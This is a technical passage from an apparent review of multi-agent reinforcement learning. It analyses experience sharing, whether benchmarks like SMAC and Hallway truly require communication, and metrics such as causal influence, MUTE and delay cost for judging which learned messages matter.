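SEAC sends every transition to every agent. Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that sending a few well-chosen ones can work better. Their method, SUPER, builds on deep Q-learning with experience replay, so each agent trains on transitions from its own store, or buffer. Every round of training has three steps:

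1. The agents act, and each puts its new transitions in its own buffer.
2. Each agent picks the transitions it predicted worst and copies them into its teammates' buffers.
3. Each agent draws a batch from its own buffer and updates its own network.

The prediction error is the distance between $Q(o, a)$ and the target that Q-learning moves it toward.

In the best-performing version, an agent stores the errors of its last 1,500 transitions and shares a new transition if its error ranks in the top fraction $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the error must be at least as large as the 150th largest stored error.

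Pursuit, one of the test tasks, shows which experiences the agents share. Eight pursuers chase 30 randomly moving targets, and at least two pursuers must surround a target to catch it. A capture gives each of them a reward of 5, and every step carries a penalty of 0.1. If a pursuer has not yet learned to expect captures, its prediction error is about 5 when one happens and close to 0 on a routine step. Its teammates therefore receive mostly experiences of captures and other unexpected events.

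The other two tasks in the table are Battle, in which two teams of six fight, and Adversarial Pursuit, in which eight prey avoid four predators. In both, the opponents were pretrained and fixed. The figures are total team rewards, averaged over three runs, with $\beta = 0.1$ for SUPER.

| Task | No sharing | Sharing everything | SUPER | One shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 181 | 148 | 455 | −139 |
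| Battle | 9.5 | 9.3 | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Adversarial Pursuit | −720 | −569 | −506 | −269 |

In Pursuit and Battle, agents that shared all their experience did no better than agents that shared none. Sharing a small random selection did not help significantly either, so which transitions agents share matters as well as how many. One possible reason sharing everything fails is that each agent's replay buffer has a fixed size. In Pursuit, the buffer holds 120,000 transitions, so if all eight agents fill it, it covers only the last 15,000 steps, and seven-eighths of its contents come from other agents.

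Gerstgrasser and colleagues varied $\beta$ in Pursuit from 0.0001 to 1 and got the best results between 0.01 and 0.1. With eight agents, each then receives 0.07 to 0.7 transitions from its teammates for every one of its own, compared with 7 when agents share everything. SUPER also beat independent learning on three tasks from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, and on a two-player version of the Atari game Space Invaders.

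Gerstgrasser and colleagues had expected one shared network to perform best, since Terry and colleagues, among others, had found that parameter sharing does very well on benchmarks. The shared network did best in Adversarial Pursuit but worst of the four methods in Pursuit, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues attribute to the need for pursuers to approach a target from different sides.

SEAC scored only 33 in Pursuit after 800,000 steps and took about ten times as long to catch up. This is weak evidence about the value of selecting transitions, because SEAC uses a different learning algorithm, which discards data after each update. Comparing SUPER with sharing all transitions is a better test, because only the selection differs.

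SUPER needs only a low-bandwidth channel between agents during training, with no central learner. The agents must have the same possible observations and actions, and the environment must respond to them in the same way, or they would learn the wrong things from each other's transitions. Even then, the sender's prediction error only roughly indicates what the receiver has yet to learn.

### Shared weights in communication experiments

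Tan's hunters needed their partners' sightings when they acted, but agents trained with SEAC, SUPER or shared weights need nothing from their teammates at execution. Many communicating teams, including CommNet's, also share weights, which can make messages look more useful than they are. If such a team beats one with neither messages nor shared weights, the gain may come from the shared weights. In the coloured warehouse, sharing one labelled network raised the return from 0.3 to 21.3 without any messages.

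Differences in weight sharing can also hide a benefit of communication. In the four-prisoner switch riddle, RIAL with separate networks failed to beat a baseline that had no switch but shared weights, but this may only be because agents with separate networks learn more slowly. DIAL's lead over the same baseline does suggest that the switch helped, because both teams shared weights. Weight sharing can't explain the lead of Lin and colleagues' autoencoder agents either, because those agents had separate weights.

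Messages and shared weights can also reinforce each other. When one network both writes and reads the messages, an agent that learns to send a useful signal updates the same weights that interpret it. A full comparison would therefore train four teams, one for each combination of messages or no messages and shared or separate weights, and use the same labels wherever weights are shared.

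## Do the standard test tasks require communication?

A comparison that controls for shared weights can still mislead if the agents have nothing useful to tell one another. Agents in most standard tasks see only part of the state, but the part hidden from one agent may be irrelevant, predictable or hidden from its teammates too. Lyu and colleagues warn in their study of critics that popular benchmarks often lack partial observability.

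### SMAC without observations

SMAC always starts a given battle with the same units in the same places. If the rest of the game were equally predictable, each unit could replay a memorized sequence of actions without looking at the battlefield. To test how close SMAC comes to this, Ellis and colleagues trained "open-loop" MAPPO agents, whose policies received only an identity number and the current time step, and compared them with agents that also received the usual observations. The critic still had the full state in training. They repeated the test with QMIX on the maps that the open-loop MAPPO agents had not completely solved.

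On four maps, the open-loop MAPPO agents performed as well as agents that could see. With eight marines against nine, or 27 against 30, their win rates were much lower than those of agents that could see, but still high. Open-loop agents failed with both methods on only four of the 14 maps, including five marines against six.

If agents can win a battle without observing it, a teammate's view adds almost nothing. Agents that do need to observe the battle may still not need to communicate, because each unit's own view may be enough. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, for example, five marines trained with MAPPO beat six in most battles without exchanging messages.

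In a second test, Ellis and colleagues trained a network to predict the team value of trained QMIX agents from the time step alone, with every feature of the state and observations hidden. Its typical error was 5% to 10% of the average value for most of an episode and about 15% at its worst. Teammates' views matter so little partly because a marine sees further than it can shoot and the two sides start close together, so a unit can usually see the enemies it might attack.

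### What SMACv2 changed

SMACv2 randomizes unit types and starting positions. In some episodes the enemy's positions mirror the team's, and in others enemies surround the team along four diagonals. SMAC gave every unit type the same sight and attack ranges, but SMACv2 uses the ranges of the real game, with a minimum attack range of 2. Its 15 scenarios vary in size from five units against five to 20 against 23.

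Open-loop agents did not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map. Hiding all the features raised the error in predicting QMIX's values by at least 12% of the average value on the SMACv2 maps tested, but by at most 7% on any SMAC map.

Random starts force agents to use their observations, but they do not guarantee that one agent knows something another needs. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a variant, the extended partial observability challenge. In it, the first unit to spot an enemy can see it normally from then on. Each other unit has probability $1-p$ of being unable to see that enemy for the rest of the episode, even at close range. They recommend $p = 0$, so that only the first unit ever sees the enemy. They also removed the list of allowed actions that SMAC gives each agent, because it reveals which enemies are within range.

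With six units against five, teams with $p = 1$ came close to solving the task in several cases, while teams with $p = 0$ struggled to reach modest win rates. Teams with $p = 0.5$ did about as badly as teams with $p = 0$. The gap between $p = 1$ and $p = 0$ is only a rough guide to what messages could add, because messages could not close it completely. If the unit that spotted an enemy dies, no unit is left to report that enemy's position.

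### Conventions and hidden facts in other benchmarks

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, show that agents can score well by relying on conventions. In their Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action at every step and predict what the others will choose, and the reward rises with the share of correct predictions. Each agent observes only its two neighbours' previous actions. Agents with memory scored 9.97, and agents that observed nothing scored about 9 because they had settled into fixed patterns of action. When two unfamiliar agents with fixed policies replaced two of the learners, scores fell to between 4 and 5 with or without observations.

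The researchers then trained new agents alongside partners that cycled through their actions from a random starting point. Agents now needed to observe their partners, and those with memory did best. The first version resembles the button game, and the second resembles the coin game because each episode has a new starting point to learn. Agents could learn it by watching, so even the second version did not require messages.

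Tessera and colleagues found a similar weakness in MaBrax, where several agents control different parts of one simulated robot. Agents that received no observations, not even the time step, still earned substantial returns on some of the robots.

In Google Research Football, each agent already observes the full state, so a well-trained player gets no new information from a teammate's message. Any gain from messages in this game must come from making learning easier, unless the experimenters first restrict what each player sees.

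Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) later audited 37 scenarios in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory, and memory significantly raised the return in 16 scenarios. It helped on all 12 maps of SMAX, a reimplementation of SMAC and SMACv2, but on none of the 16 layouts of the cooking game Overcooked. This result does not settle whether messages are useful, because a message can help where memory does not, as in the coin game, where a message adds half a point and memory adds nothing.

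The audit also tries to measure what teammates know. For agents $i$ and $j$ with histories $h_i$ and $h_j$, it estimates

$$I(h_i;\, a_j \mid h_j)$$

the information that agent $i$'s history gives about agent $j$'s action beyond what $j$'s own history gives. The estimates exceeded a baseline from shuffled data on six of nine SMAC maps and two of three SMACv2 maps. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the redesign may not have made teammates' information more important.

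This is weak evidence, because the quantity is exactly zero for any team of decentralized policies. Once $h_j$ is fixed, agent $j$'s action depends only on its own policy and its own random draw, so nothing in $h_i$ can improve the prediction. Positive estimates must come from incomplete summaries of the histories or from estimation errors, and shuffling the actions does not reproduce those errors, since it also breaks the link between an agent's action and its own history. The estimates did vary with the design of Overcooked, exceeding the baseline on one of five layouts in the fully observable version and on nine of 11 in a version that hides information. But they measure only how agents used their own histories, so they cannot show what agents would have done with a teammate's history. Tessera and colleagues caution that their results describe learned policies and not strict requirements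 of the tasks.

### Hallway and an agreed entry time

Hallway looks like a much clearer case of a task that requires communication. In the version Wang and colleagues introduced along with NDQ, two agents start at random positions in separate corridors, each four squares long, that lead to a common goal. Each agent sees only its own position and can move left, move right or stay still. The team earns 10 if both agents step into the goal at the same time. If one arrives first, the team earns nothing and the episode ends. The time limit is the length of the longer corridor plus 10, or 14 steps here.

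Agents that walk straight to the goal arrive together only if they start at the same distance, which happens in one episode out of four. QMIX agents, which could not send messages, lost about half of their games. NDQ agents won every game. The first NDQ agent to reach the square beside the goal sent a signal and waited until the other signalled that it had arrived too, and then both stepped in.

The rules also permit a plan without messages. Each agent walks to the square beside the goal, stays there, and steps in on the fourth move of the episode. An agent that starts at the far end needs three moves to reach that square and a fourth to enter, so both agents always arrive on time. They need no visible clock, because they start together and a recurrent network can count its own steps. For corridors of lengths $m_1, \dots, m_k$, the agreed entry step is

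$$T = \max(m_1, \dots, m_k)$$

which is always within the time limit. This plan is a deduction from the rules and not a result that Wang and colleagues report. If it is right, agents without messages can win every game, and QMIX's losses reflect poor learning.

Messages can still save time. Two agents that knew each other's positions could enter as soon as the one further away arrived, after 3.125 moves on average instead of 4. With a discount factor of 0.99, this raises the return by less than 1%. Messages would be more valuable if each step carried a large penalty or if the agents started at different, unknown times.

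The same plan works in the larger versions that Guan and colleagues use. Three agents in corridors of 4, 6 and 10 squares can enter at step 10. In the other version, two groups are penalized if they arrive together, so the group with corridors of 3 and 5 squares can enter at step 5 and the other group at step 10. Guan and colleagues describe frequent communication as necessary in Hallway and point to QMIX's failure, but this shows only that QMIX did not find a plan.

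In *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2025) ran 13 methods without messages on corridors of 2, 6 and 10 squares, and all of them failed. Their own method, which uses messages only in training, won almost every game.

They describe only moves to the left and right, so it is unclear how an agent waits. If every move changed an agent's distance from the goal by one, an agent that started an odd number of squares away could enter only on odd steps, and one that started an even number away only on even steps. With random starts, three agents would all be at odd distances or all at even distances in only a quarter of episodes. In the rest, they could not enter together, whatever they communicated. A success rate near 100% therefore implies that some move leaves an agent in place, as the original rules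 allow, or that the starts are not fully random.

The plan is simple but hard to discover by trial and error. An agent that moves at random in the two-square corridor will usually reach the goal before a teammate ten squares away can arrive, which ends the episode without reward. If all the agents have learned to wait beside the goal, and each then enters with probability 0.5 at every step, two agents will enter together in one game out of three, and three agents in only one out of seven. An agent also gains nothing from entering at a fixed step until its teammates choose the same one.

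Hallway also shows that the usefulness of private information can depend on the policy. Each agent's position is private and random, and it matters to a team that plays as NDQ's agents do, but not to a team that has agreed on an entry step. The test for useful private information should therefore be whether the best possible decentralized policies would do better with it, not whether one particular policy would use it.

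### Tasks in which a teammate has the missing fact

Wang and colleagues also tested NDQ on a smaller task that does need messages. Three sensors stand in a row, with area 1 between sensors 1 and 2 and area 2 between sensors 2 and 3. Target 1 is always in area 1, and target 2 is in area 2 half the time. Locating target 1 earns a reward of 20, and locating target 2 earns 30. Two sensors must scan an area together to locate its target, and each scan reduces the reward by 5. Sensor 1 cannot see whether target 2 is present, so without messages it must take the same action in both cases. The table shows the team's reward per step for each of sensor 1's actions if the other two sensors respond as well as possible.

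| Sensor 1's rule | Target 2 present | Target 2 absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always scan area 1 | 30 − 15 = 15 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 12.5 |
| Never scan | 30 − 10 = 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Scan only when told that target 2 is absent | 30 − 10 = 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 15 |

Without messages, the team can earn at most 12.5 per step, and QMIX earned that. One bit from sensor 3 raises the best possible average to 15. The gain of 2.5 comes from communication at execution, because QMIX had already reached the maximum possible without messages. Wang and colleagues also included a task in which two agents search separate rooms and have no reason to communicate, and every method scored 96.0 on it.

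Two of their StarCraft II maps follow the same principle. On 1o_2r_vs_4r, an Overseer, a flying scout, has found four enemy Reapers at a random place, and two Roaches that start elsewhere must go there and kill them. On 1o_10b_vs_1r, an Overseer has found one enemy Roach on a map full of cliffs, and ten Banelings must reach it. Only the Overseer knows where the enemy is. The others can search, so a team without messages may still win some battles, and the value of a message depends on how long the search takes. It is less clear whether some of the other maps require communication. On one, three Banelings must strike a target at the same moment, and they might manage this by agreeing on a time beforehand or by seeing one another.

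Rover-Tower and the speaker and listener task clearly require communication, because one agent must reach a destination that only its partner can see. But the symbols are ordinary actions in the environment, so every method can use them, including methods like MADDPG that add no message channel of their own. The tasks therefore measure how well agents learn a code, but not how much a team gains from having a channel. The same is true of Hanabi, where players can learn about their own cards only from their teammates' hints and play.

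In Traffic Junction, whether the cars need to communicate depends on how far they can see. Guan and colleagues limit each car's view to its own cell, so a car at a junction cannot see whether another is about to enter, and a message giving the other car's position is clearly useful. If the cars shared a clock, however, they could also reduce collisions without messages by following a timetable, at the expense of some delay. The usual score, the share of episodes without a collision, would not measure that delay.

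### What distorts the comparisons

Even on a task that needs messages, the measured gain from communication depends on how well the experimenters trained the team that doesn't communicate. Wang and colleagues ran the competing methods with default settings. Guan and colleagues also used defaults, which reduce the share of random actions from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. All methods followed this schedule, but in Hallway a team without messages may need to explore for longer, because its agents have to find an agreed entry step by chance. Tessera and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each scenario, so a weak baseline result in their experiments is more credible.

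Training lengths also vary widely. Wang and colleagues trained for 20 million steps on each StarCraft II map, and Wojtala and colleagues for 2.5 million on the simpler maps and 7.5 million on the hardest. In the SMACv2 experiments, MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped at 10 million steps. A method that leads after a short run may just learn faster, and may not lead after a longer one. Methods also differ in computing time per step. On two SMACv2 maps, Wojtala and colleagues found that three communicating methods took 1.6 to 2.8 times as long per step as QMIX.

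Most studies repeat training only a few times. The SMACv2 comparisons used three runs per method, the NDQ, MASIA and Hallway experiments used five, and Tessera and colleagues used ten. If win rates vary by 10 points from run to run, the difference between two methods has a typical error of about 8 points with three runs each and 4.5 points with ten.

Tasks with the same name may also differ. Wang and colleagues cut the units' range of sight from 9 to 2, while Guan and colleagues used a range of 9 for their main results on 1o_10b_vs_1r. Updates to StarCraft II can also alter the strength of units, so it is risky to compare win rates across versions. Guan and colleagues ran version 4.6.2. Wojtala and colleagues used shorter time limits on SMAC because simple algorithms easily solve the standard version. A shorter limit can create a need for messages, because units that would eventually have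 found the enemy without them now run out of time.

Communicating agents often also have larger networks. On the hardest maps, Wojtala and colleagues added three Transformer layers, which use attention to combine the agents' internal vectors. With vectors of length 64 and an inner layer of 512, these layers contain about 246,000 weights, roughly ten times as many as a recurrent layer of 64 units. A team with these layers might beat plain QMIX partly because its network is larger. A fairer baseline would keep the extra layers but process each agent's vector separately, in both training and execution.

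Testing on several benchmarks helps guard against the quirks of any one. Ellis and colleagues recommend it, citing a 2022 survey by Gorsane and colleagues, which found that papers at leading conferences most often used only one. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) adds tasks with rare rewards and image observations, but it assumes that agents have no message channel at execution. It can therefore provide no-communication baselines for these tasks, but it does not measure what messages would add.

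## How can one tell which messages matter?

A team may fail to use messages that its task needs, or depend on unnecessary ones. Researchers use three tests to find out which messages matter, and the results can differ widely.

### Three tests, three answers

Researchers can train one team with messages and another without, then compare their returns. They can also remove the first team's messages after training, or replace them with noise.

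In a version of the coin game, the coin lands heads 90% of the time. Agent 1 sends 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and agent 2 has learned to name the side each message stands for, so the team always scores 1.

| Test | Score | Apparent value of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Separate team trained without messages | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Same team, with messages from other episodes | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Same team, with random bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
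| Same team, silenced | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The separate team learns to answer "heads" every time, so the channel adds only 0.1. The other rows measure how much agent 2 has come to rely on the channel. If agent 2 reads an empty channel as a 0, it answers "tails" in every episode. With random bits, it answers wrongly half the time. Messages from other episodes signal "heads" 90% of the time whatever the coin shows, so agent 2 is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

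Silencing messages is still the right way to test what happens if a deployed team loses radio contact. Testing with noise shows whether the receiver uses a message's content. But neither test can establish that a task requires communication.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) make this distinction carefully in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. Each of their agents controls some joints of a simulated robot, and together they must keep a cost, which builds up while the robot exceeds a speed limit, below a set level. The agents learn mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator of the task. Before acting, each agent uses attention to combine its teammates' previous actions and internal states with its own. In the runs without communication, agents attended only to themselves whenever they acted in the real task, but the world model and the imagined episodes still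 included the messages. The table shows average rewards over three runs.

| Robot | Acting with messages | Acting without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, four agents | 1,574 | 1,657 |
| Ant, two agents | 1,836 | 1,491 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 2,527 | 982 |

Shmueli and Shperberg state that this ablation tests whether a policy trained with messages still works without them, and that they did not train a world model without communication. The drop on HalfCheetah may therefore come from training with messages and then acting without them, and a team that never had messages might do much better than 982. The silenced HalfCheetah runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,303.

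With a much stricter cost limit, the gap for the two-agent Ant widened, with a reward of 2,268 for the team with messages and 1,192 for the silenced team. These rewards are not directly comparable, because a team can collect more reward by running too fast, and the team with messages had a cost of 24.3 against a limit of 0.2, while the silenced team's cost was 0.9.

### Signaling, listening and influence

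Silencing tests a whole team at once. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, looked separately at the two ends of the channel. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if some message changes its behaviour compared with an empty message, that is, if

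$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert > 0$$

for some message $m$, where the distance is between the courses of action that the policy then follows. Nearly every agent with a channel meets these definitions to some small degree, so the useful question is how strongly it does. Eccles and colleagues built their two training losses on the same pair of ideas.

Lowe and colleagues found that most measures in use captured only signaling. One of these, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Another common measure, the entropy of the messages, captures neither signaling nor listening, since an agent that always sends the same symbol has an entropy of zero. A higher reward means better communication in a game where agents only talk, but where they also act, one method may score higher than another because its agents act better.

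Lowe and colleagues' main experiment used payoff-table games like the Climb Game, in which both agents could send messages without penalty. After training, the agents' messages gave information about their next actions, so speaker consistency suggested that they were communicating. Yet the messages had no effect on the other agent or on the game. Lowe and colleagues attribute the link between messages and actions to the task and the structure of the policy network. This can happen when the same internal vector feeds both the layer that picks the action and the layer that picks the message. If one entry of that vector is high whenever the agent is about to press A, even a message layer with random weights will tend to send different symbols before A and before B, whether or not the other agent uses them.

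Measures of listening can also mislead. An earlier one, instantaneous coordination, compares one agent's messages with the other agent's actions across many episodes. Suppose the payoffs change every episode and agent 1 always announces its move truthfully. Agent 2 uses the announcement to find its best reply, which is A in half the episodes and B in the rest. Averaged over episodes, the messages and replies appear unrelated, so the measure is 0 even though agent 2 always uses the message.

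Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed the causal influence of communication, which works within each game. It takes the receiver's situation as fixed, feeds in every possible message in turn, and records how the action probabilities change:

$$\text{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{games}} \sum_{m}\sum_{a} p(m)\, p(a \mid m) \log \frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of test games, $p(m)$ is the sender's probability of sending $m$ in each game, and $p(a)$ is the receiver's probability of taking action $a$, averaged over the messages. If the sender is equally likely to send either of two symbols and the receiver follows them 90% of the time, the influence is 0.53 bits. If the receiver ignores the symbols, the influence is 0.

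The weights $p(m)$ can make the influence 0 even when agent 2 obeys every message. In the coin game with a perfect code, agent 1 always sends 1 after heads, so $p(1) = 1$ and $p(a) = p(a \mid 1)$. The logarithm is then 0, and so is the influence. Weighting both messages equally would give 1 bit.

Influence also does not measure whether the change in behaviour was good. A false warning that makes a car stop on an empty road has as much influence as a true one.

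### The value of a single message

*MUTE* (short for Message Unlearning for Targeted Efficiency) scores a message by its effect on the team return instead. The method starts with a team that communicates freely and has learned a joint value $Q^*_{tot}$ by value decomposition. The counterfactual value of agent $i$'s message is

$$\Delta Q_i = Q^*_{tot}(\tau, \mathbf{a}) - Q^*_{tot}(\tau, \tilde{\mathbf{a}})$$

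where $\tau$ stands for the agents' histories and $\mathbf{a}$ for the joint action that the team chooses with all its messages. In $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$, the sender's action stays the same, but its teammates choose again without the message. COMA applies the same reasoning to actions.

Suppose a car announces that it is entering a junction. Another car brakes in response, and the joint value is 9. Without the message, the other car would have driven on and the joint value would have been −1, so the message is worth 10. If the other car would have braked anyway, the message is worth 0, however much information it contains. A misleading message has a negative value.

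Duplicate messages are harder to score. If two scouts report the same enemy, and the team gains 10 from hearing at least one of them, removing either report alone doesn't reduce the gain, so each has a value of 0. The Shapley value instead averages a message's contribution over all the sets of other messages it could join. It would give each report 5, but the number of sets doubles with every extra message. An earlier method, SMS, approximates Shapley values by sampling.

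Even the simpler calculation needs a number of network passes that grows with $N(N-1)$, which is 90 for ten agents. The researchers therefore trained an attention network, the message value estimator, to predict all the values in one pass. It takes the full set of messages as input, because each message's value depends on the others, and its training loss is the squared distance between its predictions and the computed $\Delta Q_i$. Giving the estimator the state as well left win rates about the same but made the final team send more messages. In Hallway, the team kept 14% of its messages instead of 2%.

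Training has three stages, which together take 4 million steps:

1. For 2 million steps, the agents learn with unrestricted messages, using a version of MASIA with a small added network that writes them.
2. For 0.5 million steps, the estimator learns the messages' values.
3. For 1.5 million steps, the agents unlearn the messages of low value.

The last stage minimizes the sum of a sparsity loss and an anchoring loss:

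$$L = \sum_{i:\, V_i \le \lambda\mu} \lVert m_i \rVert_1 \;+\; \beta \sum_i \big(Q_i^* - Q_i\big)^2$$

$V_i$ is the estimated value of message $m_i$, and $\mu$ is a running average of these estimates. With the default $\lambda = 1$, every message of below-average value is a candidate for removal. The sparsity loss adds up the absolute sizes of the entries in these messages, which pushes them towards exactly 0. Replacing this loss with a squared penalty, which pushes less as the entries shrink, lowered the win rate on nine of ten tasks. The anchoring loss, with weight $\beta = 10$, keeps each agent's action values close to those of the original team.

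Anchoring also handles the case of the two scouts. Losing one report leaves the receivers' values unchanged, but losing both shifts them and raises the loss, so the combined loss is lowest when only one scout reports. Training may not reach this minimum.

### What happened when MUTE cut the messages

MUTE's agents still won every game of Hallway after losing 99% of their messages, or 97% to 98% by the count in the researchers' appendix. In a harder version with two groups, they won every game with about 10% of the messages. But agents can in principle win Hallway with no messages by agreeing on an entry step, so results on this task alone cannot show that the method found the messages a team needs.

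Corridor, a StarCraft II battle of six units against 24, raises the same issue. MUTE won 73% of battles with about 1% of the messages, and MAPPO, which never communicates, won 77%. The researchers note that MAPPO won only 42% after 2 million steps, when MUTE's first stage ends. But both methods used 4 million steps in all, so their point concerns how fast the communicating team learned to fight, and the messages contributed little afterwards.

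The two battles in which an Overseer has found the enemy are more informative. MUTE's team kept about 20% of its messages on 1o_2r_vs_4r, which has three agents, and 6% to 10% on 1o_10b_vs_1r, which has eleven. If only the Overseer sent messages, the teams would keep 33% and 9%, so the results roughly fit a team in which the Overseer sends most of the messages.

The researchers also doubled the threshold $\lambda$, which cut more messages and silenced some teams completely.

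| Battle | Default threshold: wins (messages kept) | Doubled threshold: wins (messages kept) |
|---|---|---|
| 1o_10b_vs_1r | 74% (8%) | 39% (0%) |
| 1o_2r_vs_4r | 81% (23%) | 57% (7%) |
| Ten Zerg units against ten (SMACv2) | 55% (3%) | 54% (0%) |
| Ten Terran units against ten (SMACv2) | 57% (5%) | 48% (0%) |

Removing the last remaining 8% of messages on 1o_10b_vs_1r nearly halved the Banelings' team's wins, so those few messages seem to carry what the team needs. Removing the last remaining 3% barely changed the Zerg team's wins, so that team could have done without any messages.

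The two losses and the estimator all contribute. Without anchoring, the win rate on MMM2, a battle between mixed groups of units, fell from about 95% to below 30% as soon as unlearning began. Removing messages at random instead of by estimated value gave a win rate of about 50% on 1o_10b_vs_1r, compared with about 80% for the full method. Unlearning also has to wait until the team plays well. Shortening the first stage from 2 million steps to 1 million reduced the win rate on that map to 48%, and shortening it to 0.5 million reduced it to 25%.

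Simpler ways of cutting messages did worse there. Agents given a switch that let them stay silent still sent 93% of their messages. A direct penalty on messages brought this down to 9%, but the team won only 44% of battles. Even MUTE's win rate was about ten points below that of teams that kept communicating for all 4 million steps, which won 87% to 89% of battles on this map.

*MUTE* also gives a theoretical limit on the return that unlearning can lose:

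$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[2\epsilon + |M|(\lambda + \delta) + L \sum_{m_i \in M} \lVert m_i \rVert^2\Big]$$

In this formula, $M$ is the set of removed messages and $\lambda$ is the threshold. The proof assumes that the new team's joint values differ from the old ones by at most $\epsilon$ and that the estimator errs by at most $\delta$. Removing a message can then lower the joint value by up to the threshold plus the estimator's error. The last term covers interactions between messages, such as duplicates, where removing one is harmless but removing both is not. It assumes that the joint value changes smoothly with the messages, and $L$ measures how smoothly.

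The smoothness assumption is hard to satisfy, because agents that always take the highest-valued action can switch actions after a tiny change in a message, which makes the joint value jump. The bound is also too loose to guarantee much. With the smallest average $\epsilon$ the researchers measured, 0.15, and a discount factor of 0.99, the first term alone is 100 × 0.3 = 30, while a clean win in SMAC usually earns about 20. The evidence that unlearning is safe therefore comes from the experiments.

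### Reading the dropout curves

The researchers also applied message dropout at test time, deleting between 10% and 100% of the messages and plotting the win rate at each level. They summarized each curve by the area beneath it, which is large if the team keeps winning as more messages are deleted. MUTE had the largest area on all ten tasks. On MMM2 it was 0.808, against 0.191 for SMS, the next best. MUTE's team still won about 90% of battles there with 80% of its messages deleted. MASIA's team started with a similar win rate, but it collapsed once more than 20% to 30% of the messages were deleted.

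The researchers take MUTE's flat curves as evidence that it kept the messages that preserve performance. On MMM2, however, the flat curve suggests that the team hardly uses the channel. The team was already sending only about 2% of its messages, and it won just as often after 80% of those were deleted, leaving 0.4%. If the remaining messages were essential, deleting them would lower the team's win rate, as it did on 1o_10b_vs_1r, where the area under the curve was 0.366 although the team won 74% of battles with its messages intact, and in two-group Hallway, where the area was 0.157 for a team that otherwise won every game.

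MASIA's steep curves have the same limitation as any silencing test. Its agents learned with every message present, so the curves measure how much those agents rely on hearing from everyone. A team trained without messages could still win the same battles.

### Is a late message better than none?

A message can be valuable when an agent sends it and useless when it arrives. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, therefore compare a delayed message with two alternatives. The communication gain is the difference in expected return between receiving only that sender's messages and receiving none. By this definition both of the duplicate scouts are worth the full 10, since neither has to compete with the other. The delay cost is the distance between the action probabilities that follow from the delayed message and those that would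 follow from a timely one. The score is

$$c = \text{gain} - w \cdot D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{timely}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{delayed}}\big)$$

where $w$ is a weight that balances the two scales. If a timely message would make a car brake with probability 0.9 and the late one makes it brake with probability 0.6, the distance is 0.23. With a gain of 0.5 and $w = 1$, the score is 0.27, and because it is positive, the car should ask for the message.

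Gao and colleagues prove that the return lost to delay is at most a constant times the accumulated square root of this distance. In their method, CDCMA, critics estimate both quantities during training, and each agent learns to predict the score from what it can see, so it doesn't need timely messages at execution. Senders also include forecasts of their next few observations, so the message is less out of date when it arrives.

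With random delays of one to five steps, CDCMA had the best average result on all four tasks. On 1o_10b_vs_1r it won 92% of battles under the mildest delays and 73% under the most severe, while TGCNet, the next best method on that task, won 66% and 45%. CDCMA did worse on 1o_2r_vs_4r when the delay cost was dropped from the score or weighted too heavily. If the values were exact, the delay cost would be unnecessary, because a late message is worth using whenever it is better than no message. The delay cost may therefore help mainly by correcting for errors in the estimated gain. All the competing methods communicate, so the experiment does not measure how much delayed messages help compared with a team that never communicates.

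### Compact messages

Other measures look at the messages themselves. Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, divide the average entropy of a team's messages by its success rate, so a lower index means a more efficient team. They compute the entropy within each message, by treating the absolute sizes of its entries as probabilities:

$$H(m) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{|m_k|}{\sum_j |m_j|}$$

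The message (1, 1, 1, 1) has an entropy of 2 bits, and (4, 0, 0, 0) has an entropy of 0. This entropy measures how concentrated a message is, not how much information it conveys. An agent that sends (4, 0, 0, 0) or (−4, 0, 0, 0), depending on which way it is turning, gives its teammates a full bit of information, but its messages have an entropy of 0. An agent that always sends (1, 1, 1, 1) tells them nothing, although its message has an entropy of 2 bits. The index also does not count messages, unlike the communication rates for MUTE.

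Zhang and colleagues added the entropy, weighted according to success, to the training loss of five methods on a small Traffic Junction with five cars. For CommNet, success rose from 74% to 90% and the index fell from 7.5 to 5.5. For TarMAC, success rose from 76% to 96% and the index fell from 7.71 to 6.86. The index is the entropy divided by the success rate, so much of its fall comes from the higher success rate. The entropy itself fell by about 11% for CommNet and rose by about 12% for TarMAC. The added loss helped these teams learn the task, but the results are weak evidence that it made their messages more compact.

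An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adds an index of how much agents' messages differ from one another and another of success relative to the volume of communication. Only the second reflects what a network operator would pay for, and none of the three can be used to distinguish messages that raise the return from messages that merely accompany success.

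### Can people read learned messages?

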